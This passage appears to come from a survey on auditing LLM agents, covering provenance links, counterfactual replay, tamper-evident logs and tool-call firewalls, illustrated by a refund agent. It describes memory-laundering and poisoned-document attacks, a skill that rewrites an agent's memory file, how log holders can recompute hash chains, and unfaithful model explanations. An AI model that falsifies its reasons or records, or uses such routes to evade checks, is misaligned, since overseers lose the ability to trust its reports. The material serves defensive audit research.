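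ExecWeave's portable collector added far more overhead. In paired runs, the median increase in running time was 408.8% on a very short workload, 85.2% on a medium one and 62.3% on the longest. The short workload took only 0.09 seconds without the collector, and the measurement includes the collector's startup, which explains part of the 408.8% increase. But the longest workload still went from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. Wong and Chen say this should not be called low overhead. Their test with a real agent was a single run of a small local model with four model requests, and it checked only whether the parts worked together.

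All three teams took their measurements on Linux, and none used a busy production system. The figures suggest that eBPF capture has acceptable overhead for agents that run commands, but a deployer should time its own workload before relying on these results.

### The model's stated reasons

Some logs also include what the model wrote about its reasons. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad and colleagues, 2026) proposes structured operational, cognitive and contextual records. For the refund agent, an operational record might hold the call to `issue_refund`, a cognitive record the sentence "I am refunding the amount shown in the order," and a contextual record the payment system involved. *AgentTrace* claims to be the first open standard for structured agent logging and to provide reliable attribution of failures. Wang and colleagues list it as an unrefereed workshop poster, so those claims need independent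 support.

The word "cognitive" suggests more than such an entry can contain. The model produced the sentence about the order one token at a time, like any other text, and the log records only that the model wrote it. The sentence would look the same if the amount had come from the customer's email.

Experiments show that stated reasons can mislead. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* summarises a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who biased a model's input, for example by reordering the answer choices. The model changed its answers and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the bias. In later work by Arcuschin and colleagues, models sometimes produced arguments that X was bigger than Y and, when asked separately, that Y was bigger than X. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. Newer models may do better on such tests, but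 a low rate of contradictions doesn't show that the other explanations are accurate.

Stated reasons are still worth logging when available. In many agents they become part of the prompt and can influence later steps, and a sentence such as "I will skip the approval" is a good reason to inspect the run. The shop should label the field as model output and shouldn't accept it in place of a recorded source for the amount.

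### Sampling, payloads and retention

For a rough estimate of the storage needed, suppose the shop has 10,000 runs a day, each with 20 spans of 1 kilobyte and 10 model calls. Each call adds 1,000 tokens of new text, at about 4 bytes per token. The log then stores 10,000 tokens per run if it saves each item once, or 55,000 if it saves every prompt in full.

| Stored data | Per run | Per day | 180 days |
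|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without texts | 20 kB | 0.2 GB | 36 GB |
| Each text once | 40 kB | 0.4 GB | 72 GB |
| Full prompt at every model call | 220 kB | 2.2 GB | 396 GB |

If the shop keeps spans for 180 days and texts for 30, it needs 36 + 12 = 48 GB, which fits on a memory stick. System-level records can be much larger. ExecWeave left 12.43 MiB for its longest workload, which ran for under seven seconds, and 10,000 such runs a day would produce about 130 GB. That workload was unusually heavy on file operations, but even a tenth of that volume would exceed everything else in the shop's log.

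To save space, many systems keep only a sample of their traces. At a 10% sample, an auditor looking for one particular refund has a 90% chance of not finding its trace, and a fault that affects 20 runs has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of leaving no example. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes, including the operation and the model, that instrumentation should supply when a span starts so that a sampler can use them. But nobody knows yet whether the run will fail or pay out 260 euros. The shop could instead decide after each run ends, keeping every run that called `issue_refund` and sampling only the runs that answered a question.

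Whether to capture payloads, the texts and arguments themselves, is mostly a question of privacy. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentation to capture prompts but required an off switch, citing personal data and data size. Snowflake's gateway has one switch for telemetry and another for prompts and responses, and turning off the second doesn't delete texts already stored. The shop needs to capture only part of the payload, because its rules refer to amounts and order numbers but not to the customer's message. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to filter or shorten messages, and any shortened text should be marked as incomplete.

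### Signs of a bad record

Some faults in a record show up without any knowledge of what the agent was supposed to do:

- Orphan spans name a parent that isn't in the trace. A sampler may have dropped the parent, or a program may have crashed or passed on the wrong identifier.
- The model requested a tool call, but no execution, block or error has the same call identifier.
- A month of traces contains no timeouts and no blocked calls. The code that handles errors probably has no tracing.
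- Tool calls lack arguments.
- A single long span covers several attempts, or a retry doesn't refer to the attempt that failed.
- A tool that starts a long job has a span of a fraction of a second. The work probably continued in a process that the trace doesn't cover.
- Missing values appear as zeros. Snowflake warns that its gateway fills in cache counts only intermittently, and tells users to read a gap as unknown.
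- Traces don't identify the version of the agent or its instructions, so nobody can tell whether a change in behaviour followed an update.

The scripted test runs that measure coverage will expose most of these faults if they include a timeout, a blocked call and a script that keeps running in the background.

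## Linking actions to their sources and causes

A trace can be free of all these faults and still not show why the agent did something. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then sends an email. Wang and colleagues note that a flat log shows both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's request or the model itself. If it came from the page, an attacker may have put it there. Li and colleagues describe a file deletion that looks the same in a log whether the user asked for it or a poisoned document led the agent to it. An auditor can tell such cases apart only if the record also contains links between events, and each type of link needs a definition.

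### PROV and its extension to agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or an order record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. The refund agent and the employee who approved the chair refund are both agents in this sense. Relations connect the three types: an activity `used` an entity, an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity, and one entity `wasDerivedFrom` another.

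In the refund run, the `lookup_order` call generated the order record, and a later step used that record and produced the amount of 180 euros. This doesn't prove that the amount derives from the record, because use and generation are necessary for a derivation but not sufficient. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation occurred. This is a bigger problem for LLM agents than for most software, because every model call uses the whole prompt.

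*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover agents built on language models. It represents tool executions and model invocations as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. Developers add a one-line marker above each tool function and wrap the program that calls the model, and the software then generates the links automatically.

The use case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of possible control decisions, a routine scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. Earlier decisions feed into later ones, so one bad choice can spoil later layers. The links let a researcher start from a faulty layer and work back through the model's response, its prompt and the scores to the sensor data. The evaluation is preliminary and demonstrates such queries only on this workflow.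 The live connection from sensors to simulation was still under development.

Souza and colleagues want to use their graph to identify which input data led an agent to a decision. The graph's links narrow the search to one prompt. But if that prompt contains scores, earlier decisions and advice from the user, the links don't show which of these influenced the decision.

### Nine relations

Wang and colleagues therefore use nine relations. They take use, generate and derive unchanged from PROV, give four others a stricter meaning than PROV does, and add support and contradict, which PROV lacks because it never compares the content of two texts. The nine relations fall into four families, according to the evidence that establishes them.

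| Family | Relation | Holds if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One text, taken as true, gives enough reason for a claim or a step | Reading both |
| | Contradict | Two texts can't both be true of the same time | Reading both |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes a claim, memory or planned step unusable | Reading both, plus times and authority |
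| Content derivation | Derive | One text is a copy, extract, summary or other transformation of another | Comparing contents |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | The step would not have happened without the source | A rerun, or the log if the software itself starts the step |
| | Depend-on | The step would have had other arguments, or gone differently, without the source | A rerun |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The harness supplied the item to the step | The log |
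| | Generate | The step produced the item | The log |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The log, if the store keeps versions |

Take the first refund run, with the 180-euro lamp, and suppose that reruns have shown the agent copying amounts from customers' emails. Part of its graph would look like this:

| From | Relation | To | How the shop knows |
|---|---|---|---|
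| `lookup_order` call | generate | Order record | Log |
| Third model call | use | Standing instruction, email, order record | Log |
| Third model call | generate | Refund arguments: order 4471, 180 euros | Log |
| Email | trigger | `lookup_order` call | Reruns without the complaint |
| Email | derive | The amount of 180 euros | Comparison of texts, backed by reruns |
| `issue_refund` call | depend-on | Email | Reruns with another amount |
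| Order record | support | `issue_refund` call | An employee compared them |

The refund depends on the email, but its justification is in the order record. Here the two agreed, so the payment was correct.

An input can also influence an action without supporting it. Suppose the email had ended with a threat to leave a bad review, and that in reruns without the threat the agent asked for a photo before paying. The threat then affected the refund, but no shop rule makes a bad review a reason to pay, so the graph should have a causal link between the threat and the refund but no support link.

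A citation can lack support too. Suppose the agent tells the customer that she will have her money within 4 days under section 3 of the shop's terms, but section 3 says 14. The agent cited section 3 and derived the sentence from it, but the section doesn't support the sentence. Wang and colleagues treat a citation as the agent's own assertion of support and record an outside judgment of support as a separate link. A citation error is a pair of texts with a citation link but no support link. The reverse also occurs, for example when the order record supports the refund but the reply never mentions the record.

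Their definition of support takes the source's content as given, so a customer's email containing "I paid 195 euros" supports the claim that she paid 195 euros, even if she is lying. The graph has to record separately, as a label on the email, whether to trust it. The shop can prevent a false email from justifying a refund by wording the refund condition as "the order record shows a total of at least this amount", which no email can satisfy.

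### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

Wang and colleagues also label each link with its origin. The software emits instrumented links, and anyone with the log can reproduce them. Use and generate links are always instrumented. A person, a model or a rerun adds inferred links afterwards. The agent asserts declared links itself, for example by citing a source, and these are the weakest. If the model states its reason for a refund, that statement can only yield a declared link. Trigger links can be instrumented or inferred. If the harness repeats a payment after a timeout, the software can record the timeout as the cause, but if the model decides to look up an order after reading an email, the link has to be inferred.

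Links in a graph that mark support, contradiction or invalidation are judgments that no log contains, even if a dashboard draws all links as the same arrow. One employee may accept a photo of a cracked lamp as enough evidence for "broken on arrival", while another wants evidence that the customer didn't drop it. Whoever designs the annotation protocol has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, and report how often independent annotators agree. Claims about responsibility need the same care, because "this agent caused the loss" means that the loss would not have happened without the agent's actions, which a log can't show.

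Careful annotators can still draw different graphs of the same run, and more than one graph can be correct. One person may draw the refund as a single step, while another draws it as a model call, a guardrail check and a payment. PROV leaves this level of detail to the application. Annotators may also disagree about whether the email or a plan the model had already written triggered the lookup, and whether a passage that was in the prompt but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Comparing a graph with a single answer key therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the key, which makes any accuracy figure for such graphs harder to interpret.

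### Counterfactual replay

The usual way to establish dependence is to change one thing, run the agent again and compare. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event $e_i$ in a run $\tau$ as

$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

where $U$ scores the outcome and $\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing]$ is the run repeated from that point without the event. Replacing the event instead of deleting it works in the same way. To test whether the refund amount depends on the email, the shop could proceed as follows:

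1. From the log, rebuild the prompt exactly as it was before the model requested the refund.
2. Change the figure in the email from 180 to 195 and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agent continue with a simulated payment tool, and note the amount.
4. Do this 20 times with the changed email and 20 times with the original.
5. Compare the two sets of amounts.

Suppose the agent pays 180 euros in all 20 unchanged reruns and 195 euros in 17 of the 20 changed ones. The amount clearly depends on the email, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 is about 64% to 95%.

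Deleting the figure from the email or the order record alone would have been misleading, because the agent could still take 180 from the other. The payment wouldn't change, so the amount would seem to depend on neither source. Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Whichever source comes first makes the payment possible and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Ten sources already have 1,024 possible combinations, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates the values from a limited number of random samples.

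Shah built the method for failures such as a refund that an agent should not have issued. It reruns the remaining steps under the same random process and reports how the distribution of outcomes shifts, with confidence intervals. He also warns that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. Removing the payment call would prevent any bad refund, but the mistake may have happened several steps earlier, when the model misread the order.

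Replaying the run with a changed email, however many times, can't show which of two identical figures the agent copied in the original run. Changing the email to 195 euros creates a conflict with the order record that the original run didn't have, and the agent may handle conflicting sources differently from sources that agree. The reruns do show how the agent behaves when the email changes, which is more useful to a shop that wants to stop customers from setting their own refunds.

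### What replay costs

Each candidate link needs its own replay. For search agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, reuses the log up to that point, and reruns the rest. It repeats this for every document at every search step, so a run with eight searches needs 80 replays, or 1,600 if each is run 20 times. Scoring how useful each document looks on its own would take less computation, but the study concludes, as its title states, that this static retrieval utility doesn't predict causal utility.

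*Bridge Evidence* attributes any change in the agent's behavior after a deletion to the missing document. That is only safe if an unchanged rerun would reproduce the original, which may not happen if the model picks its words at random. The unchanged reruns in step 4 are needed to measure this random variation.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) removes much of the variation by saving the random numbers used in sampling. To choose each token, its agent adds a random number $g_i$ to each candidate's log-probability $\log p_i$ and picks the candidate with the largest sum. A replay with the same $g_i$ differs from the original only because of the changed prompt and what follows from it. This method requires control over the sampling, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks. The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident, in which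 case the replay tests a different agent.

Runs can also diverge so quickly that later steps are no longer comparable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from the list of available actions and ran the model again. The original and changed runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs at the next step, and in 22% and 27% at the two steps after that. One step after the change, the word overlap between the two runs' pages was already down to 0.52. Comparing the next decision or the final outcome therefore makes more sense than matching two runs step by step.

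Replaying a run can repeat its side effects. If the shop replays a refund with the real payment tool, it pays the customer again. Recorded results can stand in for calls that stay the same, but a changed run may look up an order that the original never touched, and somebody has to simulate the answer. Reading real data can also mislead, because the order record now shows the refund. Systems that recover from crashes face a similar problem. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) marks an external action as unknown if the program crashed after sending it and before learning the outcome. On restart, the system may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider offers one, but it doesn't send the action again.

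Some studies avoid these costs by rescoring the recorded run instead of rerunning it. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) uses this method to estimate what would happen if an agent lost one of its internal mechanisms, such as the check on its own steps. The method assumes that the agent's later actions would stay the same, and the paper acknowledges that the true effect is probably larger because errors would compound. The method can't answer the refund question, because the shop wants to know what the agent would do next.

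A better way to save money is to test fewer links. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a system called ErrorProbe, which traces dependencies back from a visible symptom to a few candidate steps before verifying any of them.

### Where to spend the logging budget

Wang and colleagues conclude that an ordinary log of steps already captures two of their relations, use and generate. More detailed logging would not capture dependence, which requires reruns or tracking of information flow, or support, which requires a judgment. They therefore advise deployers to keep logging at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on an annotation protocol.

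This argument is convincing as a claim about what logs can establish. A log of every token in the refund request would show when the model produced "180", and perhaps with what probability, but not which text the figure came from. But the argument follows from the definitions, and Wang and colleagues have not tested it by giving two teams the same budget and comparing their audits.

Finer records still help in at least three cases. The first is replay, which needs the exact prompt, every argument and result, and the model's version and settings. Annotators also need the text of the prompt, arguments and results.

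Matching rare values can also link an action to its source, without any reruns. If a tool call contains a 34-character account number that appears in one email and nowhere else in the prompt, the match is strong evidence that the number came from that email. Matching the figure 180 proves little, because it appears in both the email and the order. This kind of matching requires only a record of the tool call's arguments and the texts in the prompt, which is more detail than many step-level logs hold but far less than a log of every token.

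The third is to redesign the tool so that the link is recorded rather than inferred. The refund tool could accept only an order number and the instruction "refund the order total", instead of an amount. Ordinary code would then fetch the amount from the order record and log where it came from. Wang and colleagues would count this tracking as a capability of the running system rather than as logging, which is fair, but a shop with a simple rule about amounts will probably find the redesign cheaper and more reliable than replay. Some guardrails work on the same principle.

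Savings on token-level logs would pay for very little of the replay needed to test every run. On the earlier estimate, the shop can store a month of texts in 12 GB, but testing one link in each of its 10,000 daily runs, with 40 reruns per link, would take 400,000 reruns a day. Storing the complete texts of each step should come first, because replay can't work without them. Replay then makes sense for incidents, a random sample of runs and every new version of the agent.

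### Memory

Memory is harder to trace than anything within a single run because a saved item can remain after the evidence for it is gone. At the end of the lamp run, the agent saved the note "order 4471, lamp broken on arrival, 180 euros refunded". The refund is a fact from the payment system, but the customer is the source of the claim that the lamp arrived broken. The note presents both in the same way, so an agent that reads it next month can't tell the fact from the claim.

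Wang and colleagues recommend storing the origin of an item when the agent writes it, since a later check could otherwise only inspect the wording. For this note, the stored fields might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sources | Customer's email ("broken on arrival"); payment confirmation ("180 euros refunded") |
| Kind | One unverified claim, one recorded fact |
| Writer and time | Refund agent, version and run identifier, date |
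| Operation | Summary |
| Earlier version | None |
| Status | Valid; no known conflict |

Each time an agent retrieves the note, the system should also record the query, the items returned and the step that received them.

The loss of origin gets worse when a model condenses many notes into a few. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering because an outsider's text comes out as the agent's own memory. Attacks through memories condensed by Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic test cases. In a second set, taken from traces, 51.8% of attacks succeeded even after a filter had checked the content. The two sets differ, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much the filter helped. A filter would struggle with a memory like "this customer gets refunds without a photo" because the sentence is normal for a shop and only its origin is suspicious. The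 paper's defence instead checks a memory's origin when that memory would authorise a risky tool call.

Suppose the refund agent has five notes about lamps that arrived broken, and condenses them into the rule "This model breaks in transit, refund without a photo." The shop later discovers that two of the notes came from a fraudster's emails. Deleting those two notes leaves the rule in place. If the memory store has derive links, a program can follow them from the emails to the two notes and on to the rule, however long the chain is. The shop can then mark the notes and the rule as invalid, keep them for the audit, and write a new rule from the remaining three notes. The shop can also follow use links to the runs that had the rule in their prompts, and replay those that gave a refund without a photo.

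This is only as reliable as the recorded links. If the agent condensed 500 notes in one step and the log shows only that the step used all of them, everything it wrote becomes suspect. Wang and colleagues label such links as candidates, meaning that content could have travelled along them. *MemLineage* (2026) is meant to be more precise. It signs each memory entry to show who wrote it and builds a graph to show which entries a model derived it from. An attribution algorithm gives each link in the graph a weight. The reported overhead is below a millisecond per operation, which is negligible next to a model call. The weights are still estimates, so a deployer has to choose how weak a link must be for an entry to stay.

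Items can also go out of date without any attack. If the shop lowers its approval limit from 200 to 150 euros, a note with the old limit becomes invalid from the date of the change, even though it was true when the agent wrote it. An update link connects the new version to the old one. If the record includes the dates of the note and the change, an auditor can see that a 180-euro refund without approval was allowed in March but not in May.

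Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems, including MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM, on functions of this kind. All seven at least partly support writing and retrieval, but none fully supports handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence. In the same comparison, only security tools that track the flow of information during a run fully supported either of these. The ratings reflect the versions available at the time and don't cover the two memory defences described above. The security tools also work from outside the memory store, and their information about an item doesn't last beyond the session, so a shop that wants to trace a bad rule next month has to store the links itself.

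## Protecting the record and naming who is responsible

A shop that stores its own traces and links can also change them. If a customer or regulator disputes the 260 euro chair refund, the evidence is in a database that the shop runs. Employee 17, whose approval is in question, may be able to edit it, and so could an agent with write access to its own log. Wang and colleagues consider an unprotected log adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read the trace, but not for an audit, where the reader usually has to take the operator's word for what happened.

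### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What an auditor can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | None | Nothing about later changes | Anyone with write access can edit, add or delete entries unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries | No entries are missing or out of order, if the storage administrator is honest | An administrator can switch the protection off, and no calculation would reveal an altered entry |
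| 2, hash-chained | Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash | Nobody has changed an entry and left the later hashes as they were | Someone with write access can recalculate the later hashes or cut off the end |
| 3, signed | A private key signs entries or batches of entries | The holder of the key signed exactly this content | The key holder can sign a false entry |

Signing ranks highest because an outsider can check a signature without relying on the shop's systems. But a deployer also needs a chain, because if the shop signs each entry separately, it can delete the entry for an embarrassing refund and the remaining signatures will still be valid.

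### A hash chain on three records

With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one character of a text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash $h_i$ of record $r_i$ also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The sign $\|$ means the two are joined, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain for three events in the chair refund, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In this version, the employee approved only 210 euros.

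| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order`: order 4502, 260 euros | start | 9c1e |
| 2 | Employee 17 approves 210 euros for order 4502 | 9c1e | 47b0 |
| 3 | `issue_refund`: order 4502, 260 euros | 47b0 | e52d |

Somebody later changes 210 to 260 in record 2 to hide the violation. A program that checks the chain recalculates the hash of record 2, gets b83f instead of 47b0, and reports a mismatch. The culprit can replace 47b0 with b83f, but the hash of record 3 covers 47b0, so the mismatch moves to record 3. To make the chain consistent again, the culprit has to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end.

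Anyone with write access can do this, because SHA-256 uses no secret key, and a computer could get through the shop's 36 GB of spans in minutes. The chain therefore protects against the holder of the log only if somebody else has a copy of a recent hash. If the shop sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every midnight, it can't later present a different history up to the most recent midnight. Records written since then can still be changed, so sending the hash more often gives better protection.

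The outside copy is also needed to detect when records have been deleted from the end of the chain. Deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain of two records, so only someone who knows the hash e52d, or knows that there were three records, will notice the deletion.

No chain can detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the staff tool records an approval that nobody gave, the chain preserves it like any other entry. A chain also can't show events that nobody captured. The shop's first trace of the chair refund could have had a valid chain even though it lacked the blocked call and the approval.

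The agent's other files need protection too. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a skill (an add-on set of instructions) that told the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An intact log doesn't help if the memory that influences the next refund can change without being recorded. The shop could add a hash of the memory to the chain after every update.

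The shop can delete customers' messages after 30 days without breaking the chain if it stores the messages elsewhere and puts only a hash of each one in the chain. Short values need a random number mixed in before hashing, which the shop deletes together with the text. Otherwise, anyone with the hash of a four-digit order number could find the number by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

### Signatures and hardware attestation

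A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the shop holds the private key, it can edit the log and sign it again, so an auditor should ask who controls the key. Having the payment provider sign its own confirmations is better, because the shop then couldn't forge one for a different amount, though it could still hide one.

The software should also sign each entry when it writes it. Nian and colleagues explain that a later signature can't show that the record was unmodified before it was signed. If the shop signs its March log in April, an auditor knows only that nobody has changed it since the signing.

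Hardware attestation keeps the private key in a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's administrator should not be able to read it. The hardware signs a hash of the program it has loaded, so an outsider can check which version of the logging program was running. The program can also use a protected key to sign its entries. This makes it harder for the operator to hide refunds by substituting a program that omits them. However, Wang and colleagues warn that an attested trace can still contain a wrong inferred link, such as a claim that a photo supported a refund when it didn't.

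### What existing systems offer

Wang and colleagues classify traces by level of assurance as logged, tamper-evident or attested. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compare, including AgentTrace and PROV-AGENT, do not mention tamper-evidence, signing or attestation, though some of the systems may have such protection. Wang and colleagues also found that no level of assurance had become standard across these systems.

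Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they compared. Several of the others are safety benchmarks or audit frameworks that were never meant to store a deployed agent's log, so the low count partly reflects which approaches were selected. Agent libOS keeps detailed records of what an agent attempted, but Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to its database can alter them. The design therefore depends on trusting that administrator.

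Some designs from 2026 do include protection. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident evidence layer for AI-assisted and data-transformation workflows, and the Aegis firewall signs and chains its records of tool calls. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a design with three layers:

- **Capture.** Small pieces of code in training, deployment and serving software report events such as a new model version or a changed prompt template. People add their own decisions through a command-line tool: approvals, waivers of a normal rule, and formal statements, for example about a dataset's licence. Each decision has a named owner, a reason and a scope.
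- **Store.** An append-only file links the events in a SHA-256 chain that starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.
- **Use.** An auditor runs a program that recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The auditor can then filter the events by model, dataset or deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues claim that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. But it can confirm this for the end of the trail only if the auditor got the latest hash from somewhere else, so the outside timestamps are more than an optional extra.

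One of their examples is a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank has to establish which model version and prompt were in use and who approved them. The bank can find this in the trail, but it still has to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice.

This design mostly defines events in a model's lifecycle, from training to monitoring. Nian and colleagues point out that it doesn't define events for an agent's tool calls, retries or handovers. The refund shop could use it to see who approved the current version of the agent, but not who approved the chair refund. The accompanying Python library accepts other events, so the shop could add the missing ones itself. The library is a proof of concept, and Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of how auditors and developers use such trails to future research.

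They also suggest a way for companies to link their records without sharing everything. A model provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with the model version and a few hashes. The shop's auditor could then check that the entry exists and hasn't changed, while the provider keeps the rest private.

### From the customer to the payment

A protected record still has to name the right parties. Suppose the shop divides the work between two agents. A customer writes to a support agent, which hands the refund to a payment agent. The payment agent calls the `issue_refund` tool, which calls the payment provider. The chain of responsibility runs from user to agent to sub-agent to tool to service.

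To measure how much of such a chain an auditor can recover, Nian and colleagues start at the service and count back to the first gap. If the log omits the handover between the two agents, the auditor recovers three of the five links: the provider, the tool and the payment agent. The customer's name may well be elsewhere in the log, but nothing connects her to this payment.

Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and each entry should also include the version and the run. In Agent libOS, every process has a separate identity and can't pass on wider permissions than its own. A support agent that may refund up to 200 euros couldn't create a payment agent that may refund 500.

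A delegation token records a handover as a signed statement of who allows whom to do what, and until when. For example, the support agent might allow the payment agent to refund up to 260 euros on order 4502 within the next hour. South and colleagues proposed such tokens in 2025, with rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues discuss this proposal and note that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. The token shows that the payment agent was allowed to pay, but the auditor needs the trace to find out whether it paid and how many times.

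Shared service accounts make it harder to tell who took an action. If both agents, a nightly script and three employees all log in to the payment provider as "shop-bot", the provider's records show only that shop-bot paid 260 euros, and any of the six could have made the payment. The shop's own trace may name the payment agent, but the shop can edit that trace, unlike the provider's records. Separate accounts would cost little and would also let the shop block one faulty agent without stopping all refunds.

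The chain also has to lead to a person, since an agent can't answer for a decision or bear its consequences. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the team that started a project, the owner of the running system, and everyone who can change it or roll it back. In the shop, the record should name the person responsible for the 200 euro limit and show when someone else takes over.

A single chain sometimes omits a user who influenced the agent's action. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users through shared memory, where one user's information can affect another without any attack. If the agent saves "refund without a photo" while helping one customer and applies it to the next, the second refund depends partly on the first customer's case. The chain for that refund names only the second customer, so the auditor needs a graph of who influenced whom.

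Even a complete chain doesn't show who caused the outcome. The log can show that the payment agent sent the 260 euro payment, and the token can show that it was allowed to. But the claim that this sub-agent caused the outcome is still inferred, in Wang and colleagues' sense, and the shop would have to test it with reruns. If the support agent had already set the amount and the payment agent only passed it on, any other payment agent would have paid the same.

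### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes the log is missing altogether, for example when someone copies a report by several agents into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed implicit execution tracing for this case. It hides a statistical signal in the text while the agents write it:

1. Each agent has its own key. Before the model chooses a token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to make some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less.
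2. An auditor with a list of all the keys gives each token $j$ a score $x_j(a)$ for every agent $a$, which tends to be higher if that agent's key made the token more likely.
3. One token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

4. The auditor looks for points where the leading agent's margin over the next one shifts, divides the text there, and assigns each segment to the agent with the strongest signal.

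In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that guessed which agent wrote each token from the text alone got less than a third right. Ordinary watermarks with a separate key for each agent reached 74.4% to 84.2%, and the new method beat the best of them in each setting by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. Its advantage was larger for recovering the order in which agents followed one another.

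A second test measured how often the agent responsible for a failure could be identified. With the agents' names intact, three ways of questioning a model about the transcript found the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the names, accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5% with the hidden signal and 0% to 4.17% without it. The baselines score so low mainly because a transcript without names gives them no name to report. A random choice among four agents would be right 25% of the time, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents each case had. The signal also did little to help locate the step where things went wrong, with accuracy of 4% to 15%, compared with 3% to 10% for the baselines.

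The signal did not measurably reduce accuracy on two sets of maths problems, at least with the small model that Nian, Cao and colleagues used. But every agent must take part from the start, and the software must be able to change the model's token probabilities, which a company that rents its model often can't do. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The method also isn't designed to withstand deliberate forgery or removal of the signal, so a match is weak evidence if a culprit might have had the key.

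It also can't restore anything that the agents didn't write into the final text, such as tool arguments, approvals and blocked calls. An auditor therefore can't use it to check a rule about refunds or to repair an edited log. For the chair refund, it might show which agent wrote the reply to the customer, though a one-sentence reply is probably too short even for that.

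## Checking an action before it runs

A signed record can prove that the shop paid 260 euros for the chair, but it can't bring the money back. To prevent a wrong payment, the shop has to stop the tool call after the model requests it and before the harness runs it. At that point the call hasn't affected anything outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo.

### Allow, block or ask a person

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. When the model requests a tool, Aegis pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a server. The server allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls in a queue until a human reviewer decides.

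While a call is in the queue, the agent runs no tools and makes no model calls. It checks for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. The employee who approved the chair refund took almost 14 minutes, so the shop would need a longer limit. Aegis shows reviewers the tool, the full arguments and the signs of risk, but someone judging a refund of 195 euros also needs the order total.

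The run continues after a block, and the model may try again with other arguments or another tool, so the guardrail has to cover every route to the same effect. Aegis, for example, can't stop calls that bypass its client software. The shop must also decide in advance whether a guardrail crash should block every call, which protects the money but stops all refunds, or allow every call, which keeps refunds going without protection.

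### Reading the text

Early guardrails for language models mostly checked a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is a language model trained to label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, from the same year, is a toolkit for scripting such checks around a model. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text under a policy that the developer writes. Other guardrails compare a text's embedding with those of known attacks. All of these guardrails work best when the harm is visible in the text.

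Aegis reads the arguments of tool calls, and does so without a model:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, however deeply nested, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract.
2. It compares the texts with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and leaked personal data.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which state what form and values the arguments may have.

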